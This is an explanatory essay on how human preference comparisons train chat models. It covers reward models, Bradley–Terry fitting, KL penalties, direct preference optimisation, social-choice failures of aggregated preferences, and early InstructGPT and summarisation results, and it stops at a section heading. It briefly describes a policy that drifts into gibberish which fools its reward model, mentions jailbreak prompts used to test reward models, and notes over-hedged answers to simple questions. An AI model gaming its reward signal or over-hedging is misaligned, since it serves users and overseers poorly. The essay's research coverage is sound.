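# Human preference feedback in training chat models, and what counts as a good text

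## How human comparisons train a chat model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that score highly on a model of human judgements. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use it to turn a program that only continues text into an assistant that answers requests. In a preference comparison, a person reads two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the best one. Most of these people, called annotators or labelers, are paid contractors. The developer uses thousands of their choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a score, and then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

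Developers use human comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good text. In the 2022 Hugging Face explainer *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, Nathan Lambert and three co-authors wrote that a story should be creative, an informative passage should be true, and a code snippet should run. Training needs a loss function, which gives each output a number that training tries to reduce, and writing a single one for all of these qualities seemed intractable to them. Comparisons avoid the need for a formula because a person can choose between two condolence notes without being able to say what makes one good. They don't establish whether the chosen text is better for its purpose, or whose preferences the finished model ends up with.

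### What word prediction and word overlap miss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each of those tokens, summed over the text.

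That loss treats all tokens alike, so, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, it does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also pushes the model to give some probability to everything in the training text, including the bad writing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this problem. If half of all people believe a misconception, a developer wants the model to know about it, but certainly does not want the model to assert it in half of its answers. A third problem is that a model that has only continued human sentences can make mistakes when it has to continue its own.

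Researchers had tried to measure quality more directly by comparing a model's output with text that a person had written for the same task. The standard measure for machine translation was BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) described in *Bleu*. It is based on the idea that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional one. BLEU counts how many of the output's words and longer runs of words also occur in the reference translations. In a second paper that year, Papineni (2002) explained that single-word matches reflect adequacy and longer matches reflect fluency, while a brevity penalty prevents a system from scoring well with very short output. He reported that BLEU scores correlated highly with human judgements of translation quality.

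Translation is a favourable case, though, because the source sentence limits what a good output can look like. Even there, counting matching words can give plainly wrong scores. If the reference is "The tenant must leave by Friday", then "The tenant must not leave by Friday" reverses the meaning, yet six of its seven words match. "She has to be out before Saturday" keeps the meaning but shares no words with the reference.

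ROUGE applies similar counting to summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues checked it against human judgments. When labelers compared two summaries from a model that had only learned to imitate human summaries, ROUGE scored the one they preferred higher about 57% of the time. For the better summaries from a model that had already been through preference training, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The probability that the imitation model assigned to a summary predicted the labelers' choices no better than ROUGE did.

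### From simulated robots to chat models

The alternative came from work on video games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which behaviour looked better. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, in under an hour, although nobody had written a formula for a backflip or could have demonstrated one in that body. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language. They used 5,000 comparisons to make GPT-2 continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and 60,000 to make it summarise, though the summariser mostly copied sentences. Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarising in 2020 with larger models and much closer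 contact with their labelers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to many kinds of task, from brainstorming to rewriting. They trained InstructGPT on requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's web interface. Its labelers preferred it to the much larger GPT-3, and ChatGPT followed the same year.

### The pipeline, step by step

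InstructGPT is still a good example because OpenAI published the sizes and settings. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which it had pretrained to predict the next token of internet text. Ouyang and colleagues called this objective misaligned because it differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

The next stage was fine-tuning on demonstrations. Contractors wrote the answers they thought a good assistant should give to about 13,000 prompts, and the team continued ordinary next-token training on these answers. Prediction loss was again an imperfect measure of quality. The loss on held-out answers stopped improving after one pass through the data, but the team trained for sixteen because the extra passes raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

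The fine-tuned model then answered each new prompt several times, giving different responses because sampling involves chance. A labeler ranked four to nine of these responses. A ranking of four contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a labeler could produce many comparisons after reading the prompt carefully once. This stage covered 33,000 prompts. The labelers had not written most of them, so they had to infer what the customer wanted.

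In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes practice as of 2026, Lambert advises teams to collect comparisons on responses from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own style of phrasing. He also cautions that the winning response is only preferred to the alternatives shown, and all of the responses may be wrong.

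Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from a fine-tuned language model by replacing the final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) even for a chat model of 175 billion, because training the larger size was unstable. They also processed all the comparisons from one prompt together, because when they shuffled the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model trained on each response repeatedly and overfitted within one pass through the data.

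Chat models are trained with a reward model because there are too many outputs for people to score directly. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million sampled responses through the last stage of training, with at most 60,000 human labels. People judge a small sample, and the reward model extrapolates from those judgments to score the rest.

In that last stage, the language model acts as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is a probability distribution over responses. It receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely, in steps small enough to keep training stable. Ordinary gradient training doesn't work because the score arrives only when the response is complete, and the choice of one discrete word over another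 is not differentiable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels. A team can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy, refit the reward model and repeat the process.

### Why people rank instead of scoring

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than absolute scores. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues also found that people struggled to make fine numerical distinctions consistently, and that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores on artificial tasks. On a ten-point scale, one annotator's 7 may be another's 5 even when both prefer the same text. The Hugging Face explainer attributes this noise in scores partly to differences in people's values. Ranking removes differences in how people use the scale, but it cannot remove those differences in values.

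Scores can also be harder for a system to learn from. On the simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues gave one version of their system the true scores and another only comparisons. The version given comparisons did much better, probably because the scale of the scores varied so much. On the video games, neither version was consistently better, so the case for comparisons depends more on their being easy for people to make than on their being better data in general.

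Many interfaces let the annotator rate how much better one response is, on a scale with five or eight steps, but Lambert notes that common practice still reduces this rating to a winner and a loser before training the reward model. This discards the strength of the preference, so a choice between two nearly identical replies looks the same in the data as a choice between a kind letter and a cruel one.

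### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

To turn winners and losers into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It holds that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Write x for the prompt, A and B for the responses, and r for the score:

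P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible under this formula. For each comparison the loss is:

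loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The first column of the table shows how much higher the reward model scores one response than the other. The last two columns show the loss when the annotator prefers the higher-scoring response and when the annotator prefers the lower-scoring one.

| Score gap | Predicted preference | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
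| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A confident prediction lowers the loss a little when it is right and raises it a lot when it is wrong. Suppose that 73% of annotators prefer a formal reply to a chatty one. If the reward model scores the formal reply 1 point higher, the average loss is about 0.58. A gap of 0 gives 0.69, and a gap of 3 gives 0.86 because the 27% who disagree add so much to the loss. The loss is therefore lowest when the gap predicts the 73% split. The reward model learns only this gap, which can be the same for a mild preference that everyone shares and a strong disagreement between two groups.

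Under this formula, comparisons determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to all of those scores changes no predicted preference, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the best policy unchanged. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a legal summary that scores 2. Developers set the zero point by convention; Ouyang and colleagues placed it at the average score of the answers their labelers had written.

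The assumption also predicts near-certain agreement when the gap between two scores is large enough, but tired people sometimes click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of responses were random, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

### Holding the model near its starting point

A policy that does nothing but chase the reward model's score will find texts that the score overrates. Hugging Face's authors warn that it can drift into gibberish that fools the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the model it started from. Training then maximises the average, over prompts and over responses that the policy writes, of:

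r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The second term grows when the policy writes a response y to which the starting model gives a low probability, and β sets the strength of this penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the human-judged outputs used to train the reward model.

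In their story experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic. They asked annotators to judge only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive. Part of the standard for a good continuation therefore came from the starting model and the books it was trained on, rather than from the annotators.

The penalised objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is the starting model, reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

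π_opt(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model can give only two replies to a prompt, a stiff one with probability 90% and a warm one with probability 10%, and the reward model scores the warm reply one point higher. With β at 1, the warm reply's probability rises to 23%. At 0.5 it reaches 45%, and at 0.1 it exceeds 99.9%. When the penalty is weak, a modest difference in scores can therefore nearly eliminate the lower-scoring reply. Ziegler and colleagues used values this low, setting β to 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, with rewards scaled to a variance of one.

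Real training does not reach this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could calculate it in a test with a known reward, and after two million samples their policy still fell well short, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula still shows the direction in which training pushes the model. It also implies that a response with zero probability under the starting model will have zero probability after training, however much people would have liked it.

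### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning is expensive and often unstable, and Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without it. They read the formula for the best policy backwards. If a reward determines a best policy, then a policy reveals the reward for which it would be the best:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too many to add up. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting what is left into the loss from above gives:

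loss = −log σ(β × log(π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)) − β × log(π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on this loss, which is computed from the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to responses. DPO needs no separate reward model and samples no new responses during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the loss still penalises drifting from the starting model, implicitly, through the comparison with that model.

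At first the two models are identical, so every gap is zero and the loss on every comparison is 0.69. To open up a gap of 1 with β at 0.1, training has to raise the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000. Because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, this is a change of about 5% per token over 200 tokens. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and gives the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model's text could degenerate.

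In theory, DPO and the longer pipeline have the same objective, but they train on different data. Reinforcement learning keeps scoring new responses from the changing policy, while basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. In their usual form, both assume the Bradley–Terry model, so doubts about whether one score can represent many people's choices apply equally to DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to inspect.

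### What else goes into the training signal now

By 2026 developers were also using alternatives to human comparisons, partly because of cost. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at about half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and says much of the early data has to be thrown away. Many newcomers instead use AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons, or a reward model that someone else has trained. Developers of chat products can also collect comparisons by showing users two answers and asking them to choose, though some use these votes only to evaluate their models.

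A language model that gives feedback in place of people still needs a standard to judge by. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work in which people supplied only a rubric (a written list of criteria), and a language model used it to label the texts. Rather than choosing between texts, people then have to write down what the choice should depend on, which brings back some of the difficulty that comparisons were meant to avoid.

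For some tasks, a computer can check the answer, so no annotator has to say which of two responses is better. A developer can pair a correct mathematics solution with an incorrect one, or use unit tests to do the same for code. The check can also serve as the reward itself, which is then called a verifiable reward. Lambert extends the idea to instructions with a testable condition, such as a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. The developer prompts a model once with the condition and once without it, then marks the poem written with the condition as the winner. Lambert also judged that poem to be better in his own example, but the check tests only for the letter g and doesn't measure the poem's quality.

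Of the texts in the 2022 explainer, code can now get much of its training signal from tests, and an informative passage can get some from known answers. The story still depends on a person's preference or a machine's imitation of it. Lambert reports that paid human work has also shifted and, apart from comparisons, now goes mainly into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do.

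Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest chat models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model had come with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Someone who finds a chat model's condolence notes cloying therefore can't tell whether that style came from human or AI preferences.

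## What a single score can represent when standards differ

Two people can disagree about a text because they want it for different purposes. Someone who needs the gist of a report before a meeting prefers a short summary, while someone facing an exam on it prefers a long one. Each would probably accept the other's choice on learning the purpose, so a developer could settle the disagreement by recording what the summary was for. Other disagreements can't be settled by adding facts about the text or its purpose. For example, two friends of the same widow can read the same condolence note, and one finds its mention of heaven comforting while the other finds it intrusive.

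Standard reward modelling does not separate these cases, because the training data don't include the reason for a choice.

### A 60/40 split, worked through

Suppose a prompt asks how vaccines work and doesn't say why the user wants to know. The starting model can give a short answer or a long one, and is equally likely to give either. 60% of annotators imagine skimming the answer and choose the short one. The other 40% imagine studying it and choose the long one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting gap between the two scores satisfies:

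σ(gap) = 0.6, so gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) = 0.405

The optimal-policy formula from the previous section then multiplies the starting odds by exp(gap / β). If users divide in the same way as annotators, the results are:

| β | Odds of short over long | Share of short answers | Users who get the answer they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% | 60% |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the annotators' split, but it chooses answers at random instead of matching them to users, so barely half of users get what they want. With β at 0.1, that share rises slightly, but users who are studying get the long answer only about once in sixty requests.

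Suppose the prompt now states the purpose, while the annotators' tastes stay the same. If 95% of them choose the short answer when the prompt mentions skimming, 95% choose the long one when it mentions study, and the rest click the wrong button, the score gap becomes ln(19), or 2.94, in favour of the answer that suits the purpose. With β at 1, the model gives 95% of users the suitable answer, and with β at 0.1 almost all of them get it.

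These figures assume that there are only two possible answers, that the developer has enough comparisons to estimate the 60% accurately, and that training reaches the optimum. In practice training doesn't reach it, so the 98% is not a forecast. The same gap could also come from annotators who all slightly prefer one text, and Bradley–Terry describes that case well. But if 60% of readers like the condolence note's mention of heaven and 40% don't, Bradley–Terry treats a difference in values as noise.

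### Strength of preference

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from response A and nothing from B, while 40% gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. A wins the vote 60 to 40, and the score gap is again 0.405, but the average benefit is 0.6 units from A and 4 from B.

The average makes sense only if one person's unit is worth the same as another's, which is a large assumption, and if everyone counts equally. The vote count assumes that people always choose the response that benefits them. If they instead choose as Bradley–Terry predicts, making more mistakes when less is at stake, the people with 1 unit to gain pick A only 73% of the time and the people with 10 units pick B almost always. A's share of the vote falls to 44%, and B wins. The votes can therefore reflect some of the intensity of people's preferences, but they barely distinguish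 a person with 10 units at stake from a person with 1,000, because both choose B practically every time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users are slightly better off, but a minority lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

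They also prove that no method that learns from comparisons alone can always rank options correctly by average benefit. In the example with A and B, if the 40% gained only 1 unit from B, people who always choose what benefits them would make the same choices as before, but the average would now favour A. Any method that receives only those choices must give the same answer in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them.

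### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be the annotator's purpose, income or values, the criterion in the instructions, or a lapse of attention. Their main theorem is about what the fitted scores mean when hidden context varies.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people judge by different standards, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to their comparisons ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule. In a Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. This is equivalent to ranking candidates by their average share of the vote against each rival. The proof assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited comparisons with every pair equally likely to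 come up, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

Adding a third answer about vaccines, the long one with padding, shows what this can do. The skimmers rank the short answer first, the long one second and the padded one last, while the people who are studying rank them long, padded, short. The table shows each answer's share of the vote against the others, with fitted scores measured relative to the short answer.

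| Answer | Against short | Against long | Against padded | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The long answer now scores highest, although 60% of annotators still prefer the short one to either alternative. If all three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the long answer about 95% of the time. Before the third answer was added, it gave the short answer 98% of the time. The only change is the added answer, which everyone considers worse than the long one, so the long answer wins every comparison between them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can rank another option above the one that beats every other head to head. In preference training, the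 developer's models produce the responses being compared, so a change in that mix can change which response scores highest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count amounts to replacing each person's benefit from a response with that response's percentile in the person's own range, and then averaging the percentiles. This underweights extreme preferences, which hurts the students who need the Pell Grant. But they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, which is one argument for the Borda count. They also show that the fitted order matches the order of average benefits if the hidden context adds random variation that is independent from one response to the next and has the same distribution for all of them. Variation from annotators' tiredness might come close to meeting this condition, but variation from whether readers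 are skimming or studying doesn't, because a purpose that raises the value of the short answer lowers the value of the long one.

Under Borda voting, annotators can also get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. If the skimmers claimed to prefer the padded answer to the long one, the long answer's average would drop to 40% and the padded one's would rise to 50%, so the short answer would win with 60%. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but people who care how a public chatbot talks about their group have more.

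Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in real data. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset mixes comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful response with comparisons in which they chose the more harmless one, and a reward model trained on the mixture isn't given the criterion behind each choice. The team tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chat model into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 25% for a model trained on both kinds of comparison and 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. However, the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response to an ordinary prompt.

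Their remedy is a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the mixture, which revealed the conflict without any labels for it. When the team judged each response by the bottom of its range, another version scored the harmful answer higher for 13% of the jailbreaks, and its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower than the standard model's. The tests covered only reward models, not chat models trained on them, and criteria as different as helpfulness and harmlessness are probably easier to detect than two tastes in prose.

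### Which axioms the usual method violates

Social choice theorists study rules for turning individual preferences into a collective decision, and judge those rules by axioms, or minimum requirements. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter ranks one response above another, the collective ranking does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of responses, the rule produces that ranking.

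The vaccine example violates majority consistency. The majority ranks the short answer first, the long one second and the padded one last, but the fitted scores put the long answer first. Ge and colleagues note that the Borda count still respects unanimity, so the fitted scores satisfy Pareto optimality as long as the reward model can score every response independently. Real reward models can't do that, because they compute scores from features of the text so that they can judge responses nobody has compared. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest such model, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They found that fitting this model with Bradley–Terry can violate both axioms, even when the data include every voter's complete ranking.

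A method can overrule a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this happens and points out that four responses are enough. In a similar case, replies are scored on length and warmth. Reply A scores 2 on length and 1 on warmth, B scores 1 on both, and C scores 0 on both. 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them C, B, A. Reply D is almost the same as C, but shorter by a tiny amount and warmer by half that amount. The majority like length but care three times as much about warmth, so they prefer D to C. The minority care only about brevity, so they also prefer D.

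The best-fitting weights are about 0.20 for length and 0.10 for warmth. D therefore loses more for being shorter than it gains for being warmer, so it scores below C even though everyone prefers D. The disputed comparisons between A, B and C determine the weights because they involve large differences. C and D are so alike that the comparison between them hardly affects the loss.

More flexible reward models can also violate Pareto optimality by ranking a response above one that everyone prefers to it. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree and for some small neural networks. For weighted sums, they show that Pareto optimality holds in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large, although majority consistency can still fail there. Ge and colleagues instead design a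 rule that ranks responses by their number of head-to-head wins, as far as the features permit, and never overrules a unanimous preference.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and a proof that a method can fail doesn't show how often it does. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that large groups of annotators are seldom unanimous. Developers also usually adjust the features during training. The Borda result seems the more pressing of the two, since it requires only ordinary disagreement among annotators.

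### Arrow's theorem

Writers on this subject often cite the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can do all of the following: produce a consistent ranking whatever the individual rankings are, rank one option above another whenever everyone does, rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoid simply copying one person's ranking.

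Collective scores can still be meaningful under the theorem, but every rule it covers fails at least one of its conditions. The Borda count fails the condition that the order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, which is why the padded answer could reverse the order of the other two answers. A rule that averages measured benefits falls outside the theorem if the benefits can be compared across people, because it uses information about intensity that rankings lack.

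Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, invokes Arrow's theorem but concedes that its formal conditions do not transfer directly, because preference training fits continuous scores to probabilistic choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds another mismatch, which is that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chat model can write any of a vast number of texts and changes as the developer collects more data. Gârbacea keeps Arrow's conclusion that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. That is fair, and the Borda results support it more directly than Arrow's theorem does. But it applies only to real conflicts, and the theorem does not prevent a model from giving short answers to people who are skimming and long ones to people who are studying.

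### Whether one person has a single scale

So far each annotator has had a clear ranking. A deeper doubt is whether even one person's judgements fit on a single scale. The classic justification for assuming so is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns choices between gambles, which suits a chat model, since the model writes responses at random and training maximises their average reward. The theorem has four conditions:

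- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

A person who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function, which is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

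Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, accept that the theorem in theory justifies building such functions, but argue that human judgements break its conditions. In complex settings, preferences may not be transitive or even comparable. They also drift over time, perhaps even within a long labelling session, and the layout of the choices on the screen affects what people choose. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the related point that, after training, a model goes on optimising for the preferences recorded in its training data while its users and the world change.

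In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) focus on completeness, the assumption that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. They argue that two options can be good in such different ways that neither is true. Their example is a choice between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. A plain elegy and an ornate one might be incomparable in the same way. If they were exactly equal, fixing one clumsy line in the plain elegy would make it the better poem, so a reader who still can't choose after the fix didn't consider them equal to begin with. An interface that requires a choice will still record one of them as the winner.

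Despite these failures, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving homework problems, where people readily trade one value against another. They object to using it to measure what is good for a person across all of life. Even when each person meets the four conditions, their combined preferences may not fit a single scale. If three equal groups rank three poems ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three poems the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair.

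### Average, personalised and role-based targets

Some of the reasons for keeping an average default are practical. Gârbacea, who opposes such a default, summarises the argument that current models already serve hundreds of millions of people effectively and that personalisation would add cost, complexity and new risks. A common standard also lets users know what to expect, and outsiders can audit one shared system much more easily than a different one for each user. Users who want something else can often ask for it.

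There is also a theoretical case, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace to the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose every person and the AI system meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the system follows any preference that all the people share. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of the people's utility functions. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, since someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should consider each equally likely.

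But preference training produces something closer to a Borda count of the annotators than to Harsanyi's average. A Borda count leaves out how strongly people hold their preferences, which his argument depends on. Preference training also tends to serve the same people badly each time. Gârbacea describes a user in the minority on formality, detail and style at once, for whom the default is wrong in all three respects. Inviting users to ask for something different helps only those who know what to ask for. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant, for example, won't ask about it.

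Gârbacea proposes learning each user's preferences instead. A developer can give the reward model a representation of the user as an extra input, fit small add-on modules for different users, or put a user's history into the prompt. This would make much of the hidden context visible, and unlike a stated purpose, it could also help where people's values differ. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks, over models without personalisation. She would limit personalisation to matters such as tone, length and level of expertise, require safeguards on value-laden topics, and keep accuracy and safety the same for everyone.

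Her argument that averaging partially satisfies everyone and fully satisfies no one is weaker than it looks, because in the 60/40 example the majority get exactly what they want 98% of the time. A compromise doesn't necessarily win even when one is available. If a medium-length answer is everyone's second choice, it wins an average of 50% of the vote against its rivals, while the short answer wins 60%. Both points make the minority's complaint stronger.

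Gârbacea is concerned that a system fitted to a person's preferences can also use them to flatter and persuade that person, and may gradually shape the preferences it is meant to serve. Her limits on what may vary between people are meant to prevent this, but they bring back the original problem, because someone has to set them for everyone. They are also hard to set, because she treats a preference for direct answers over nuanced caveats as a legitimate difference between people, yet removing the caveats from medical advice can change what the reader believes. Knowing who is reading also doesn't establish their purpose, since the same person may skim one day and study the next.

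Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target altogether. In their view, annotators mostly judge things such as how well a response follows the instructions, rather than report what they personally want. They call these goodness-of-a-kind judgements. A lawyer can recognise a good summary of a contract without wanting to read one. On this account, comparisons are evidence about a standard, and the standard should come from the system's role. A good assistant would not presume to know what a person values, would leave hard choices to that person, and would refuse to harm others. The people affected should negotiate such standards, and a popular preference would not automatically win. For example, even if users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

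This is the most convincing account of what annotators are doing when they judge a legal summary. It is less convincing for a poem, because the role of assistant does little to determine what makes a poem good. One objection is that people may not agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on principles is easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences, that people can use separate systems where nobody else is affected, and that a developer can otherwise rely on norms people would agree to. But this last option gives a great deal of discretion to whoever decides what people would agree to, which in practice is likely to be the developer.

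Even when people agree on the norms, those norms have to be combined into a single score. Hollender and Kraiczy apply their results to this problem, with principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness in place of voters. A response can be more helpful and less toxic than another and still receive a lower reward.

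## What training on preferences does to text in controlled experiments

A feature such as length or flattery can get into a chat model's writing because annotators like it, because the reward model gives it more weight than annotators do, or because optimisation pushes it beyond anything the annotators saw. Nobody can tell from the finished text alone which of these happened. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one stage of training at a time, or by changing one feature of a text and keeping the rest the same.

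### Early results on summaries and instructions

In a 2020 experiment, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Labelers then compared a model's summary of each post with the poster's own. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when it came from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preferences, and 43% of the time when it came from a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries.

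Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences scored higher than the imitation model of the same size on all four, with the largest gap on coverage. Labelers gave 45% of its summaries a 7 for overall quality, compared with 20% of the imitation model's summaries and 23% of those written by the posters.

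These figures are meaningful only if the labelers applied the researchers' definition of a good summary, which was one that faithfully conveys the post to a reader who can't see it. Labelers made the same choice as a researcher in 77% of comparisons, while two researchers agreed with each other in 73%. On this narrow task, the labelers' votes were therefore about as good a guide to which summaries met that definition as the researchers' own.

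Ouyang and colleagues got a similar result in 2022 on a much wider range of requests. Labelers preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's outputs to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Some of that advantage came from training on demonstrations written by contractors, which GPT-3 was not trained on. But labelers also preferred InstructGPT in 73% of comparisons with a baseline fine-tuned on demonstrations alone, so the preference stage contributed too.

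InstructGPT, the model labelers preferred, was also more accurate in some ways. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising, it made things up in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Its scores fell on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, but mixing ordinary next-token training into the last stage recovered most of the loss. It also sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. People who had produced none of the training data preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so it had not merely learned the particular tastes of its own labelers.

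The models behind both results are long out of date, but the results still show that modest amounts of human judgement can improve text, at least by the standards of people like those who supplied the judgements.

### How more optimisation makes text worse

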